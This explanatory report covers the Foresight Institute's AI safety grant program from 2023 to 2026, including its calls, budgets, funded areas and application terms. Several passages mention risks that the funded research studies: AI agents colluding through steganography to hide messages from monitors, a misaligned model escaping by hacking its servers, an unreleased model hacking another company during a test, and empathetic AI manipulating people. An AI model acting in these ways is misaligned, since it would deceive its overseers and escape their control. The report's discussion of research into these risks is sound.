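# Foresight Institute's AI safety grants and the neglected approaches they fund

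## What the program is and how it changed from 2023 to 2026

The Foresight Institute is a nonprofit in San Francisco that supports emerging technologies through grants, prizes, fellowships and events. Since August 2023 it has run a grant program for AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm. The program started with about $1 million a year and three subjects that Foresight thought other funders were neglecting: computer security, neurotechnology, and futures in which many AI systems and groups of people share power. Foresight added automated research and forecasting in 2024. The program is now called AI for Science & Safety Nodes, and it offers workspace and computing in San Francisco and Berlin as well as grants.

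In this program Foresight is a regranter, which means it distributes other donors' money as smaller grants. It invites applications through requests for proposals (RFPs), which are public calls describing the projects a funder wants and its terms. Foresight runs the program because it is worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It thinks AGI may be close, and favours projects that can show results within one to three years.

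### From nanotechnology to AI safety

Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded the institute in 1986, according to Foresight Institute's *About* page. That spring Drexler had published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book on machines that would build products atom by atom, and most of the institute's events over the next thirty years were about this kind of nanotechnology. But its interest in AI, security and decentralised cooperation also predates the grants. In its own history, Foresight describes AGI and atomically precise manufacturing as the two central technologies Drexler wrote about. The agenda for a members' meeting in November 1995 included computer security, as "important for safe development of nanotechnology". In 2017 Foresight held events on blockchains, including one that also covered object-capabilities, a way of building software so that each component can use only what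 it has been explicitly given. So when Foresight chose security and decentralised cooperation for its AI grants, it could draw on people it already knew.

The clearest account of how Foresight Institute picks subjects is Duettmann's *AMA* (2023), a public question session that its chief executive, Allison Duettmann, held on 20 March 2023, five months before the grant program launched. She wrote that Foresight weighs how much attention an important issue already gets against how much its own community can add. From 2017 to 2019, for example, it held yearly workshops on how great powers and companies might coordinate over AGI. Once many others were working on governance, it turned to bringing security and AI safety people together. It also returned to whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works in enough detail to behave as it does, because it now expected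 AGI sooner. Both subjects went into the grant program that August.

That weighing is roughly what Foresight means by its usual word, "underexplored". The more common term is "neglected", which describes work that gets little money or attention relative to its possible value. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) excluded general alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, on the grounds that many funders already support it. Foresight concentrated instead on human capabilities, automated research and secure cooperation. The RFP contains no spending figures to support its claim about other funders. Half of Duettmann's test concerns what Foresight's own community can contribute, so the test will tend to favour subjects the institute already knows. That seems a reasonable way for a small funder to choose, but it does not survey the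 whole field.

In its first call, published in the 2023 launch newsletter, Foresight Institute invited proposals to map each subject, including work on why that subject might be a poor one to focus on. By late 2024, the published list no longer included this invitation.

### The calls in order

Foresight has changed the program's terms often enough that an applicant using an old announcement could easily get the funding amounts, eligible subjects or deadline wrong.

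| Date | Subjects | Announced pool per year | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Three | $1–1.2M | None; rolling review |
| November 2024 | Four | $1.5–2M | Quarterly |
| January 2025 | Four | $4.5–5.5M | Quarterly |
| Spring 2025 | Four, with twelve preferred kinds of project | About $5M | Quarterly; next 30 June |
| Autumn 2025 | Four, with notice of a change of focus | $4.5–5.5M still on the page | 30 September |
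| Nodes, from late 2025 | Seven | About $3M (2026 figure) | 31 December 2025, then monthly; quarterly by mid-2026 |
| September 2026 | Three groups of subjects | None stated | 31 October 2026 |

In November 2024, when the program was fifteen months old, Foresight Institute added a fourth subject and ended rolling review. From then on, applications were due at the end of March, June, September and December. People sometimes think the program began in 2024 and accepts applications at any time, probably because they have confused two announcements.

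Two months later the pool had more than doubled. Foresight then narrowed what it wanted to fund. In spring 2025 it published requests for proposals naming twelve kinds of project across the four subjects, and said it would hold other projects in those subjects to a much higher bar. In May, Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) recommended against general proposals altogether.

The larger program changed before the year ended. Foresight posted a notice on its *Secure AI Grant* page that the focus was shifting, that the third-quarter round would fund "only a small number of exceptional projects", and that decisions might be slow. The notice is undated, but *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, a listing on an effective altruism opportunities board, gives 30 September 2025 as the deadline for that round. The Foresight page still listed a pool of $4.5–5.5 million, so applicants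 who read only the funding terms would have expected a much larger round than Foresight planned.

Foresight Institute next launched AI Nodes, physical hubs with workspace, events and local compute, meaning computers on site or under the group's own control rather than rented from a large cloud company. The first two, in Berlin and the Bay Area, marked the institute's fortieth anniversary. The institute feared that AI would concentrate computing power, talent and decisions in a few hands, and it wanted researchers to have somewhere else to work. The list of subjects grew to seven. Two of the additions, longevity biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology, have little to do with AI safety itself, and the second is the institute's original field.

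The deadlines changed again, this time to monthly rounds that were to continue until the hubs were full. fundsforNGOs, a site that collects grant notices, gives the first deadline as 31 December 2025, and a listing for *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* shows a round closing on 31 May 2026. By mid-2026, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* page again listed quarterly deadlines and gave an annual total of around $3 million.

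That $3 million is hard to compare with the earlier pools because it also covers longevity and nanotechnology, which Foresight exempts from its AI safety criteria. Foresight says it gives larger grants in the safety subjects but has not published the split. Funding for safety therefore fell from its 2025 level by more than the headline drop from about $5 million to $3 million, though how much more is unknown.

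The latest call had a single closing date, 31 October 2026. In the version of 7 September, Foresight Institute grouped its subjects under local compute, coordination and accountability, and AI-first science, where "AI-first" means that AI does the main work rather than being added to an existing research plan. Security and forecasting no longer have their own headings, although security was one of the program's three original subjects. A slightly different version of the call adds a community-run hub in Cape Town, set up with the Cape Institute for Safe AI. Foresight estimates three months for review, so decisions should come around the end of January 2027. No newer call appears to have opened by early December 2026.

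### The shortage in the first round

After the launch, Foresight asked for more money on Manifund, a website where projects publicly ask for donations. The appeal is undated, but it mentions only the three original subjects, so it must have been written between August 2023 and November 2024. Foresight had spent $440,000 by then and planned to give out about $1 million a year. If it kept to that pace, the appeal dates from early 2024, though this is a guess.

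The $440,000 went to ten projects, an average of $44,000 each. Foresight believed they could have made good use of $2.4 million, so they received about 18% of what it would have liked to give them. It often paid only the lower bound of a request. Foresight considered another twelve applications worth supporting but gave them nothing. They had asked for between $890,000 and $3.1 million in total, presumably from the applicants' smallest workable budgets to their most ambitious ones.

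Together, the two gaps left Foresight $2.9–5.1 million short. Everything it wanted to fund would have cost $3.3–5.5 million. The top of that range matches the top of the pool it announced in January 2025, though that may be a coincidence.

These numbers come from a fundraising appeal, and the organisation asking for the money also judged how much could be well spent. There is no outside check on whether the twelve rejected projects were good. Still, the numbers show that Foresight chose to use a fixed budget to give several people part of what they wanted, when it could have funded two or three projects in full. Depending on the project, $44,000 might buy a fifth of the value of $240,000, or much less if the project never reaches a useful size.

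Foresight set a goal of $1 million and a ceiling of $3 million. It planned to spend 80% on grants and 20% on running the program, including evaluation, due diligence and advisers' fees. It acknowledged that the projects might turn out worse than expected, and that even successful projects would achieve little if the three subjects turned out not to matter for AI safety.

### Who pays, and how much has gone out

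In its Manifund appeal, Foresight mentioned a recurring donation of about $1 million a year for the program, which would have covered nearly all of the original pool. It did not name the donor. By 2026 Foresight was crediting private funders, Protocol Labs (the company behind the decentralised storage network Filecoin), and two investment firms, Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital. It does not say how much each gives. Sonia Arrison of 100 Plus Capital also sits on Foresight's board, so at least one funder is not independent of the institute. Directors often give to the charities they oversee, and there is no sign of anything improper.

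The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, recommended a $1 million grant to Foresight in July 2023, a month before the launch. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023) page describes the money as support for Existential Hope, a separate Foresight project on positive visions of the future, so it isn't counted here as funding for the program.

All the pools in the table are amounts Foresight announced it planned to spend. The best evidence of what it did spend is Form 990, the annual return that American nonprofits file with the tax authorities. Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, a digest of the 2024 return, shows $1,468,345 in grants paid that year. Siviq lists $109,058 for 2022, the last full year before the program.

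The 2024 figure covers every Foresight program, so the AI safety share has to be estimated. Eleven American organisations received $778,845. Two of them received $30,000 in total for general purposes, and the other nine received $748,845 in research grants. Five of those nine also appear on Foresight's lists of grantees and work on subjects the program covers: FAR AI ($107,110), Convergence Analysis ($77,116), MATS Research ($70,000), the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies ($50,000) and Neurotrust ($50,000). Their grants, about $354,000 in total, can be assigned to the program with fair confidence. Another $596,000 went abroad and $93,500 went to individuals in the United States. The recipients of both amounts are not named in the digest.

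The AI safety grants of 2024 totaled between $354,000 and about $1.44 million. The total is probably closer to the upper figure, because Foresight gave away so little before the program existed. If its other grants had stayed at their 2022 level, the program would account for about $1.36 million. The announced pool was $1–1.2 million for most of 2024, and Foresight seems to have roughly kept to it.

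Nothing comparable exists for 2025, when the announced pool was three to four times Foresight's total grant payments in 2024 and larger than its entire spending that year, $3.75 million. Foresight may well have had the money. ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, which collects the returns, shows revenue rising from $3.56 million in 2023 to $9.36 million in 2024, and the Siviq digest lists a single non-cash gift of $4.49 million in 2024. That gift may have helped fund the pool's jump to $4.5–5.5 million soon afterward, but the return does not tie it to AI safety, and Foresight also put $2.4 million into an endowment in 2024. ProPublica's figures stop at 2024, and the third-quarter round was small, so it would be unwise to assume that Foresight paid out $5 million in 2025.

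## The approaches it funds and the case for each

Until late 2025, Foresight spread its AI safety money over four areas: security, multipolar scenarios, automated research and forecasting, and neurotechnology. Better computer security would be worth having even if AGI were decades away, but the case for emulating brains depends heavily on how soon AGI arrives. Foresight usually describes a project's aims in a few lines and leaves out its results, so the arguments for the projects are easier to judge than the work itself.

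### Security

Power grids and AI companies run on software with undiscovered flaws, and AI makes it faster to find and exploit those flaws. Foresight Institute argues that human defenders who react to one attack at a time cannot keep up. One of its grantees also worried that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, might escape human control by hacking the servers it runs on. Secure software would help defend against both kinds of attack.

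Automated vulnerability discovery uses AI to attack a system and find its flaws before someone hostile does. It can reduce the number of flaws but cannot show that none are left. Formal verification can go further by providing a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program has a stated property, for example that it never reads memory it is not allowed to read. ARIA (2026), a British government research funder, says such proofs eliminate entire classes of attack. Some evidence for this comes from outside the laboratory. From 2012 to 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a program that produced verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter. Expert attackers could not break it, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*.

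Cryptography could help AI developers and outside inspectors audit AI systems together. A developer may fear that an inspector will leak its secrets, and the inspector cannot simply accept the developer's own report. A zero-knowledge proof could let the developer show that a statement about its model is true without revealing the model. Multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its data private. Foresight Institute wants to make these methods efficient enough for auditing large AI systems.

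OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for working with private data, received a grant to support a partnership of this kind. It had signed an agreement with the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, to set up infrastructure for safety research across companies, research groups and governments. Another grant went to ETH Zurich, apparently to Florian Tramèr, though Foresight lists people and projects separately and this report matches them by their order. The project was to state exactly what an attacker can do when a developer uses cryptography to watermark a model or to protect it from inputs designed to fool it. The applicants expected to break many existing schemes because the designers had never specified what an attacker could do. Foresight elsewhere describes the project as "identifying overlooked vulnerabilities" but does not name a paper.

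Critics of formal verification usually object that it takes too much expert labor. *AI for Program Reasoning* says that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, while *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* puts the figure at about 27. seL4 has 9,300 lines of code, so at the higher figure each expert verified about 340 lines a year. Foresight wants AI to do most of this work, which is a good approach because a computer can check a proof with little compute, no matter who wrote it. ARIA is building an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce verified software.

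Choosing the right property to prove is harder to automate. A program can meet its specification and still be insecure if the specification leaves something out, and no proof about software will stop an employee from giving away a password. ARIA argues that closing off the software routes still lets defenders concentrate on the others and makes a successful attack more expensive. Attackers can also use vulnerability finders, so the tools' value depends on defenders running them first and fixing what they find.

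### Multipolar scenarios

Foresight Institute prefers a multipolar future, in which many AI systems and human groups hold power and none dominates, because it thinks concentrating oversight in one institution or model creates its own risks. But agents that are safe individually can still do harm together, so Foresight funds work on how they interact.

Part of this work aims at better agreements. An AI agent negotiating for someone could compare far more deals than a person can and look for one that leaves every party better off. An AI mediator could help people find terms they would not have reached alone. If this worked on a large scale, it might help with problems where everyone would gain from restraint but nobody wants to go first, such as a race between AI developers. A Cooperative AI Foundation call on multi-agent safety excludes AI mediation between people, so Foresight may be filling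 a gap.

A deal can benefit everyone who makes it and still harm others, as when firms fix prices. To keep an agreement, the parties need to communicate, check that the others are complying and punish cheating. Two AI agents could use the same abilities to deceive the person supervising them. This is a particular problem for proposals to have AI systems monitor one another, since the monitor has to refuse to collude with the system it watches.

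Foresight has recognised the risk of collusion between agents from the start. In its 2023 launch call, it asked for scenarios that "avoid collusion". In *Coordination and accountability*, one of the three parts of its September 2026 call, it admits that systems for cooperation "can also make collusion and manipulation easier". It proposes building safeguards into the same structures that let agents cooperate. That is a reasonable research aim, but the safeguards will only work if someone can detect collusion.

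One Foresight grant, apparently to the Cooperative AI Foundation, was for testing whether AI agents under hostile oversight can collude through steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. The project was also to develop tests of how models exploit each other in negotiations. Christian Schroeder de Witt, a researcher at the University of Oxford, co-wrote a 2024 paper on steganographic collusion, *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation cites. Foresight's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lists de Witt as a past grantee but doesn't list his project, and nothing connects the paper to the grant.

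Foresight also paid to maintain and improve the web application behind Intelligence Rising, a series of workshops in which officials and executives play through possible AI futures. The grantee appears to be Jonas Emanuel Müller of Convergence Analysis. The software makes the workshops easier to run, and the applicants said demand for them was rising. Foresight gives no attendance figures or examples of decisions the workshops changed.

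### Automated research and forecasting

If AI speeds up AI development, safety research must speed up too or fall behind. Foresight Institute therefore funds open-source AI assistants that read papers, propose hypotheses and run experiments. It is particularly interested in tools for safety work, such as testing models or studying what happens inside them.

The case for AI forecasting is that it could give people more warning of technological change. People cannot keep forecasts up to date for every important technology, let alone for the ways technologies affect each other, but AI forecasters could run around the clock. Testing them on long-range questions is slow, because a five-year forecast normally takes five years to score. Foresight invites work on "past-casting", in which researchers train a model only on data from before a certain date and then ask it about later events whose outcomes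 are known. The method depends on keeping later information out of the training data, because otherwise the model could recall the answer instead of predicting it.

Foresight Institute funded an open-source forecasting bot and research tools by Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus, a website where people make and score predictions. It also funded Lovkush Agarwal at Cambridge to automate at least one part of the safety research process and to study how safety researchers use AI. Foresight has not published accuracy scores for the bot alongside the grant or said which part of the process Agarwal automated.

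A general research assistant probably speeds up capabilities work as much as safety work. It cannot distinguish experiments that will make a model safer from those that will only make it more capable, and once the code is open, anyone can use it. Foresight asks applicants to address dual-use risks and plan against misuse, but it also wants the tools to be open source, and it does not explain how a grantee should do both.

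A better reply is that the large AI companies don't need a small grantee's assistant. ARIA observes that AI agents now write software far faster than engineers can, so another general coding tool adds little to what those companies have. But it also adds little for safety researchers. The grants most worth making are therefore for tools that are hard to use for anything but safety research, such as a better test for deception. Forecasting is easier to defend than general research automation, because knowing when a capability will arrive is mostly useful for preparing for it.

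### Neurotechnology

Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025) called this area "Neurotech to Integrate with or Compete Against AGI". Work in this area aims to make people more capable or to make AI more like people.

Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or send signals into it, are part of the effort to make people more capable. Foresight Institute hopes they will help people understand AI systems better and intervene faster. But Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, called these interfaces an "expensive, time-consuming, and high-risk" route to alignment. Participants at the institute's workshop also noted that smarter people could build unsafe AGI faster.

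Tuning AI models on brain data is much cheaper. Researchers train a model further until its internal activity resembles recordings of human brains, hoping that its behaviour will also become more human. A related project, which needs no brain recordings, tests whether a model deceives less when it represents itself and others in similar ways. Rao records a good objection to work on artificial empathy in general: a system might learn to understand people's feelings without caring about them, which would make it better at manipulation.

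Whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular brain in software, is the most ambitious idea in the program. A lo-fi emulation is a cheaper model that learns to predict an organism's behaviour from behavioural and neural data, without copying the brain's full structure. Participants in the 2024 workshop made rough estimates of what each approach would take:

| Approach | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
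| Detailed human emulation | $2–4 billion | About 10 years |
| Lo-fi mouse emulation | $20 million or more | 4 years |
| Lo-fi human emulation | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Over $1 billion | Over 5 years |
| AI with human social traits | $1 million | 3 years |

These numbers are very uncertain. Elsewhere in the same report, a working group allowed 20 years for a comprehensive lo-fi model of a human.

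#### Would an emulation share human values?

The central hope, as described in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), is that an emulation would be "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Nobody would have to write human values down or train them into a machine. Maria Avramidou of Oxford made this argument at the 2024 workshop but added that values could drift as emulations copied themselves and adapted to new surroundings. Not everyone has good values to begin with, so much would also depend on whose brain was emulated.

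The argument also depends on copying the right things. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. Both match a brain's outputs, but an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably produce an invented answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary.

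By this standard many lo-fi emulations would be simulations. Catalin Mitelut, a Foresight grantee, plans to record the brain activity and behaviour of rodents and train a model on the recordings, much as developers train language models on text. A human version might act like its original in familiar situations and quite differently in new ones. Rao lists this among the risks of the lo-fi approach. It seems to me a serious one,

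 because an emulation working alongside AGI, or against it, would meet new situations all the time.

#### Could anyone build one in time?

According to Foresight's 2023 workshop report, the strategy requires that AGI not arrive extremely soon, that a concerted effort be able to speed up emulation considerably, and that this effort not create other dangers. Zanichelli and colleagues give reasons to doubt that emulation can advance fast enough. They estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. No method has yet recorded individual spikes from nearly all the neurons of any animal's brain at once.

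The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But at $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To fit the workshop's estimate of $2–4 billion, the price per neuron would have to drop below five cents, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Logan Collins, another grantee, is developing an X-ray method that might image a human brain in about a year. But imaging is only part of the cost, and a wiring diagram does not show how each neuron behaves.

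Foresight gave seed money to a project on that last problem. Its researchers want to control and measure all of the about 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and learn how each one turns inputs into outputs. In late 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still described work of this kind as proposals.

#### What if the research only gets halfway?

If the science instead went well, researchers would produce many partial models before a complete one. A working model of how part of the cortex learns could be very valuable to an AI company, but it would carry none of the values that made emulation attractive. Because the harm would come before the main benefit, a project that stalled halfway could leave the world worse off than if nobody had started it. Filling gaps with machine learning increases this risk, since it can make the model more capable without making it more human.

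Participants in the 2023 workshop knew of this worry but did not agree about it. Some thought that short AGI timelines strengthened the case for emulation, because the world would need an aligned alternative soon. But short timelines also leave less time to finish one. The workshop reports also suggest that partial progress could help safety, for instance by improving human feedback to AI systems, though it might help capabilities as much or more.

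Lisa Thiergart, then at the alignment training program SERI MATS, stressed keeping technical insights confidential. Confidentiality directly addresses how the harm would happen, but it conflicts with Foresight's present terms. *AI-first science*, the part of Foresight's September 2026 call that covers emulation, requires grantees to release their code, data and outputs as open source. Foresight's current grants are probably too small to do much harm of this kind. The objection becomes stronger the better the research goes, and Foresight has not yet published an answer that would hold up if the research went very well.

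### What the September 2026 call keeps and adds

Foresight still funds both detailed and lo-fi emulation, but it now places them under science, next to nanotechnology and longevity. It no longer mentions brain-computer interfaces or models tuned on brain data by name. Work on cooperation between agents continues under the heading "supercollaboration and decentralized alignment", which also includes some verification.

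Decentralised alignment means keeping capable AI safe without one central authority, for example by having agents check each other. Foresight is interested in researcher Andrew Critch's proposal to use boundaries as a basis for coordination. Combining everyone's preferences into one goal is very hard. Agents may find it easier to agree on which boundaries to respect, such as those around a person or a community, so that each party keeps something protected even if cooperation fails. Foresight had already funded a small workshop on boundaries under its security heading. The main difficulty is agreeing where the boundaries lie, since almost anything one party does affects others to some degree.

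Locally owned compute is a newer subject. According to Foresight Institute's *Local Compute*, five companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power. Researchers who rent from such companies risk exposing their data, paying higher prices or losing access. Foresight wants prototypes of AI clusters that ordinary people could run at home, and a business plan for selling them. It hopes independent researchers could then test AI systems without a large company's permission.

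Foresight admits that open source and open compute "can be dangerous in some ways", but replies that centralisation has risks too. It does not spell out the dangers, but an obvious one is that nobody can notice misuse of a machine in someone's house and cut off access, as a cloud provider can with a customer. The danger will grow as open models improve, because the same cluster will run more capable ones. Whether the benefits justify the danger depends on who buys the clusters, and Foresight will have little say in that under a plan to sell them widely.

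The human empowerment grants fund research on when people should keep control over AI. Foresight thinks control is worth keeping where it improves results, where a person ought to be responsible, and where giving it up would be irreversible. In other cases, keeping control may only waste the benefits of AI. Foresight also wants ways to detect when human control is only nominal, such as when a reviewer approves every AI recommendation without reading it and so offers no protection.

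AI insurance is meant to give someone outside the AI companies and governments a reason to measure risk. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will want to know how likely they are, and can charge careless developers more. Foresight Institute cites a case from the summer of 2026 in which an unreleased model hacked into another company during a test and no rule required anyone to report it.

Foresight acknowledges that the worst AI disasters would cost more than any insurer could pay, so ordinary premiums would not reflect them. Its suggested remedies include shared funds among developers, catastrophe bonds and liability for near misses. Near-miss liability looks especially useful because a developer would pay before a disaster, while it still had the money. But it assumes that smaller accidents will come first, which Foresight expects only "if we are lucky".

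The rest of the call mostly covers what to do if AI goes well. Foresight Institute wants replacements for ageing tissue, AI tools for designing molecular machines, and biostasis, the reversible preservation of organs or whole people until medicine can help them. Some of the nanotechnology money could go to defences against misuse.

### Published results

The best-documented product of the program is the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Foresight Institute lists two of the report's authors, Maximilian Schons and Isaak Freeman, as grantees. Schons's web page for the report lists Foresight as one of three funders, but the preprint credits only the Fieldcrest Foundation. The finished report is 175 pages long, includes contributions from 41 outside experts, and comes with 24 public datasets and a calculator for estimating the cost of an emulation project.

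The report is substantial and useful to anyone planning research on emulation, but it contains much less about AI safety. Foresight described the grant as funding a report that would cover the technology's "societal implications", but Zanichelli and colleagues left out ethical and social questions. They mention easier alignment as one possible motive for emulation but do not test the idea.

For most other projects, Foresight's grant pages give only the aims. They contain no evaluation of the program as a whole, though one may exist elsewhere. Foresight requires grantees to report regularly on their spending and their progress against agreed milestones, so it should have much of the information an evaluation would need.

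## How applications are judged and what a grant provides

Applicants to the September 2026 call filled in an online form and could ask for money, workspace, compute or any combination. Foresight Institute staff first check each proposal for fit and quality, then send the strong ones to technical advisers. If a proposal gets further, Foresight may send written questions or arrange a short call. Decisions take about three months and are due around the end of January 2027. Foresight receives too many applications to give unsuccessful applicants individual feedback.

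In early 2025, Foresight Institute said at least three technical advisers would assess every proposal that passed the first check, and that each of those applicants would get a 15-minute interview. The current terms don't specify a number of advisers, and they make the interview optional. In late November 2026, after the October applications were in, Foresight was advertising for more advisers. It may still use three per proposal, but the terms don't guarantee it. Without feedback, applicants can't tell whether an adviser found a flaw in the plan or the subject just didn't fit, so it is hard for them to decide whether to reapply.

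### Sharing an application with Lightcone Commons

Applicants can let Foresight pass their proposal to Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors choose grants together. Oliver Habryka, who runs it, explains the method in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Evaluators rank the projects they would fund, and donors either choose evaluators to follow or pick projects themselves. When several donors want to fund a project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Habryka expected the first round to give out $15–25 million, at least five times what Foresight planned to award in all of 2026.

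Opting in takes almost no effort and might bring in a second funder. But donors on the platform can read all the applications before committing any money, so applicants should leave out anything they want kept private. Foresight says only that it "may" share selected applications. Habryka closes each round two months before announcing results, so the cutoff for the January 2027 round would be about 22 November. If Foresight shares a proposal after that, the applicant will probably wait until April for an answer.

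### Due diligence, payment and reports

Before paying, Foresight asks successful applicants to confirm their connections to the institute, disclose any bankruptcy or ongoing criminal proceedings, and provide tax documents, an itemised budget and a project plan. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) lists further requirements for organisations, including the names of directors and recent financial statements. The question about connections is sensible because Foresight draws heavily on its own community, but the institute does not say whether a connection disqualifies an applicant or only changes who reviews the proposal.

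Most grantees get the money in one lump sum. For larger, multi-year projects, Foresight may pay in instalments, releasing each one after the grantee has completed and reported on the previous milestones. All grantees send brief updates on their spending and progress, which the 2025 rules required twice a year. They handle their own taxes. Foresight may publicise a project's title and leader, but grantees can ask to keep the project private.

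### What Foresight looks for

Individuals, teams and organisations can apply, including for-profit companies if they explain why they need a grant. Foresight requires grantees to release their results as open source, so a company's best explanation is probably that investors won't pay for work it has to give away.

Foresight Institute judges proposals on seven criteria:

- fit with the chosen subject
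- effect on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects
- meaningful progress in the short time Foresight expects before AGI, with concrete results in one to three years
- AI-first work
- the team's ability to do the project
- high risk with high potential reward
- open-source output

Foresight publishes no weights for its judging criteria. The main September call still covers longevity and nanotechnology but no longer mentions their exemption from the AI safety criteria, so it is unclear how a project on preserving organs would score on AI risk.

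Foresight Institute counts a project as AI-first if AI does the main work or if the project would have been too slow, costly or complex without AI. For example, a researcher who has AI agents classify thousands of incident reports and checks a sample by hand would probably qualify, but three analysts who read the reports themselves and use a chatbot to tidy their notes would not. Foresight would rather pay for automation and compute than for a large team.

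Foresight asks for results within three years but also encourages speculative projects, and these aims can conflict. A speculative project can meet the deadline if its main idea can be tested quickly. A researcher who suspects that AI agents can hide messages from a monitor can test this in months, and will learn something whatever the result. Whole brain emulation is much harder to fit into three years, since even optimistic estimates for a human brain are seven years or more. Someone working on it would have to propose a smaller piece, such as a better way to record from neurons. The criteria also favour teams with proven expertise, which makes it harder for a newcomer with a risky idea to get a grant.

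The wording of milestones matters for grantees paid in tranches, because the next payment depends on "successful completion" of the last milestone. A researcher who promises to test five models for collusion can meet that milestone whatever the tests find. Promising to show that a monitor catches collusion would risk the next payment if the monitor failed.

### How the terms changed

In 2023, Foresight Institute asked applicants only for their background, a short project summary, a budget and at least two references. By 2025 it had published a list of work it would not fund, which included general alignment research, applications of AI in areas such as healthcare and education, and anything outside its four subjects. The terms changed again with the Nodes.

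| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical grant | $10,000 to over $300,000 | $10,000–100,000 | $30,000–100,000; more is possible |
| Time to decision | 8–12 weeks | About two months | About three months |
| Open-source output | Not a general criterion | Preferred | Required |
| Taking part in a Node | No Nodes yet | Strong priority | Strong priority |

The 2025 rules excluded AI for medical research, but Foresight now funds some of it under longevity. The top of the usual grant range has fallen by two thirds, so a team that could have asked for $300,000 in 2025 now needs an exception or another funder. Grants for human empowerment and AI insurance tend to be smaller than the rest. Foresight doesn't explain why, but much of that work is on decision rules and policy designs, which need little compute.

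A funding-only application is a request for money from someone who does not plan to take part in a Node. In early September, Foresight Institute said it would consider these "only in exceptional cases". By late November it had removed that sentence, but it still strongly prioritised people who would take part in person, so I doubt the practice has changed much. Taking part can mean working regularly at a Node or visiting for sprints (short periods of concentrated work), so people who live elsewhere have a chance if they can travel to San Francisco or Berlin.

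The open-source rule changed more. In the first half of 2026, Foresight Institute accepted specific reasons for not publishing. The September terms apply the rule to code, data and outputs, and list no exceptions. This is awkward for security researchers, because if their tool finds a flaw in widely used software, publishing the flaw immediately would help attackers until someone fixes it. They should agree on a publication date with Foresight before accepting the money.

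### A worked budget

Suppose a researcher wants to spend six months testing whether small open AI models collude when they negotiate. Salary is $48,000, at $8,000 a month including taxes, and compute is $12,000, so the direct costs are $60,000. Foresight can also pay overhead, meaning shared costs such as administration, of up to 10% of direct costs. Here that is at most $6,000, which would bring the total to $66,000. Many universities charge much more than 10%, so academics should check that theirs will accept the cap.

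The salary is modest for San Francisco. *AI Node Manager (San Francisco)* (2026), a Foresight Institute job advertisement, lists a salary of $110,000–145,000 a year. At that rate, $48,000 would last four to five months.

The compute money pays for renting GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), an Nvidia H100, an older but still widely used GPU, rented for about $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026. At that price:

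$12,000 ÷ $2.95 per hour ≈ 4,070 GPU-hours

This would keep one H100 running day and night for most of the six months, or eight of them for three weeks. Prices vary a lot between providers. The median advertised price in mid-October was $3.53 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and at that price the same money buys only 3,400 hours. Prices also move quickly. The price of the H200, a newer chip, rose 14.7% in the last week of November, and three months pass between the deadline and the decision, so it would be wise to leave some slack in the budget. A researcher who doesn't need an H100 could use an older A100, which Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists at $1.35 an hour from one provider.

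Most small experiments fit easily within the compute provided. An evaluation tests how a model behaves. If a small model produces 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, 10,000 test conversations of 2,000 tokens each take less than six hours. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further. If each run on a small open model takes 20 GPU-hours, which is a guess, the researcher could try 100 versions and have half the compute left. Simulations with many agents use about as much compute as evaluations that produce the same amount of text. Formal proofs need GPUs only to generate candidates, because an ordinary computer can check them. Rented GPUs don't help with tests of closed commercial models, because the researcher pays the developer for each use.

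Training a large model from scratch is out of reach, and so is training a fairly small one on a modern amount of data. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per training token. For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

An H100 might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the training would take about 500,000 GPU-hours. At $2.95 an hour, it would cost nearly $1.5 million, more than 120 times the compute budget. For unusually large projects, Harvard's Kempner Institute lends its faculty up to 64 GPUs for 30 days. That comes to about 46,000 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what the training would take.

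### What Node compute adds

If a Node supplied the GPUs, the researcher could spend the $12,000 on another six weeks of salary. Applicants state how much compute they need and why. In the first half of 2026, Foresight Institute offered eligible projects either a compute budget or, especially when privacy mattered, time on its local machines. When it announced the Nodes, Foresight also let people apply for free compute or workspace without a grant, and applicants can still ask for one kind of support without the others.

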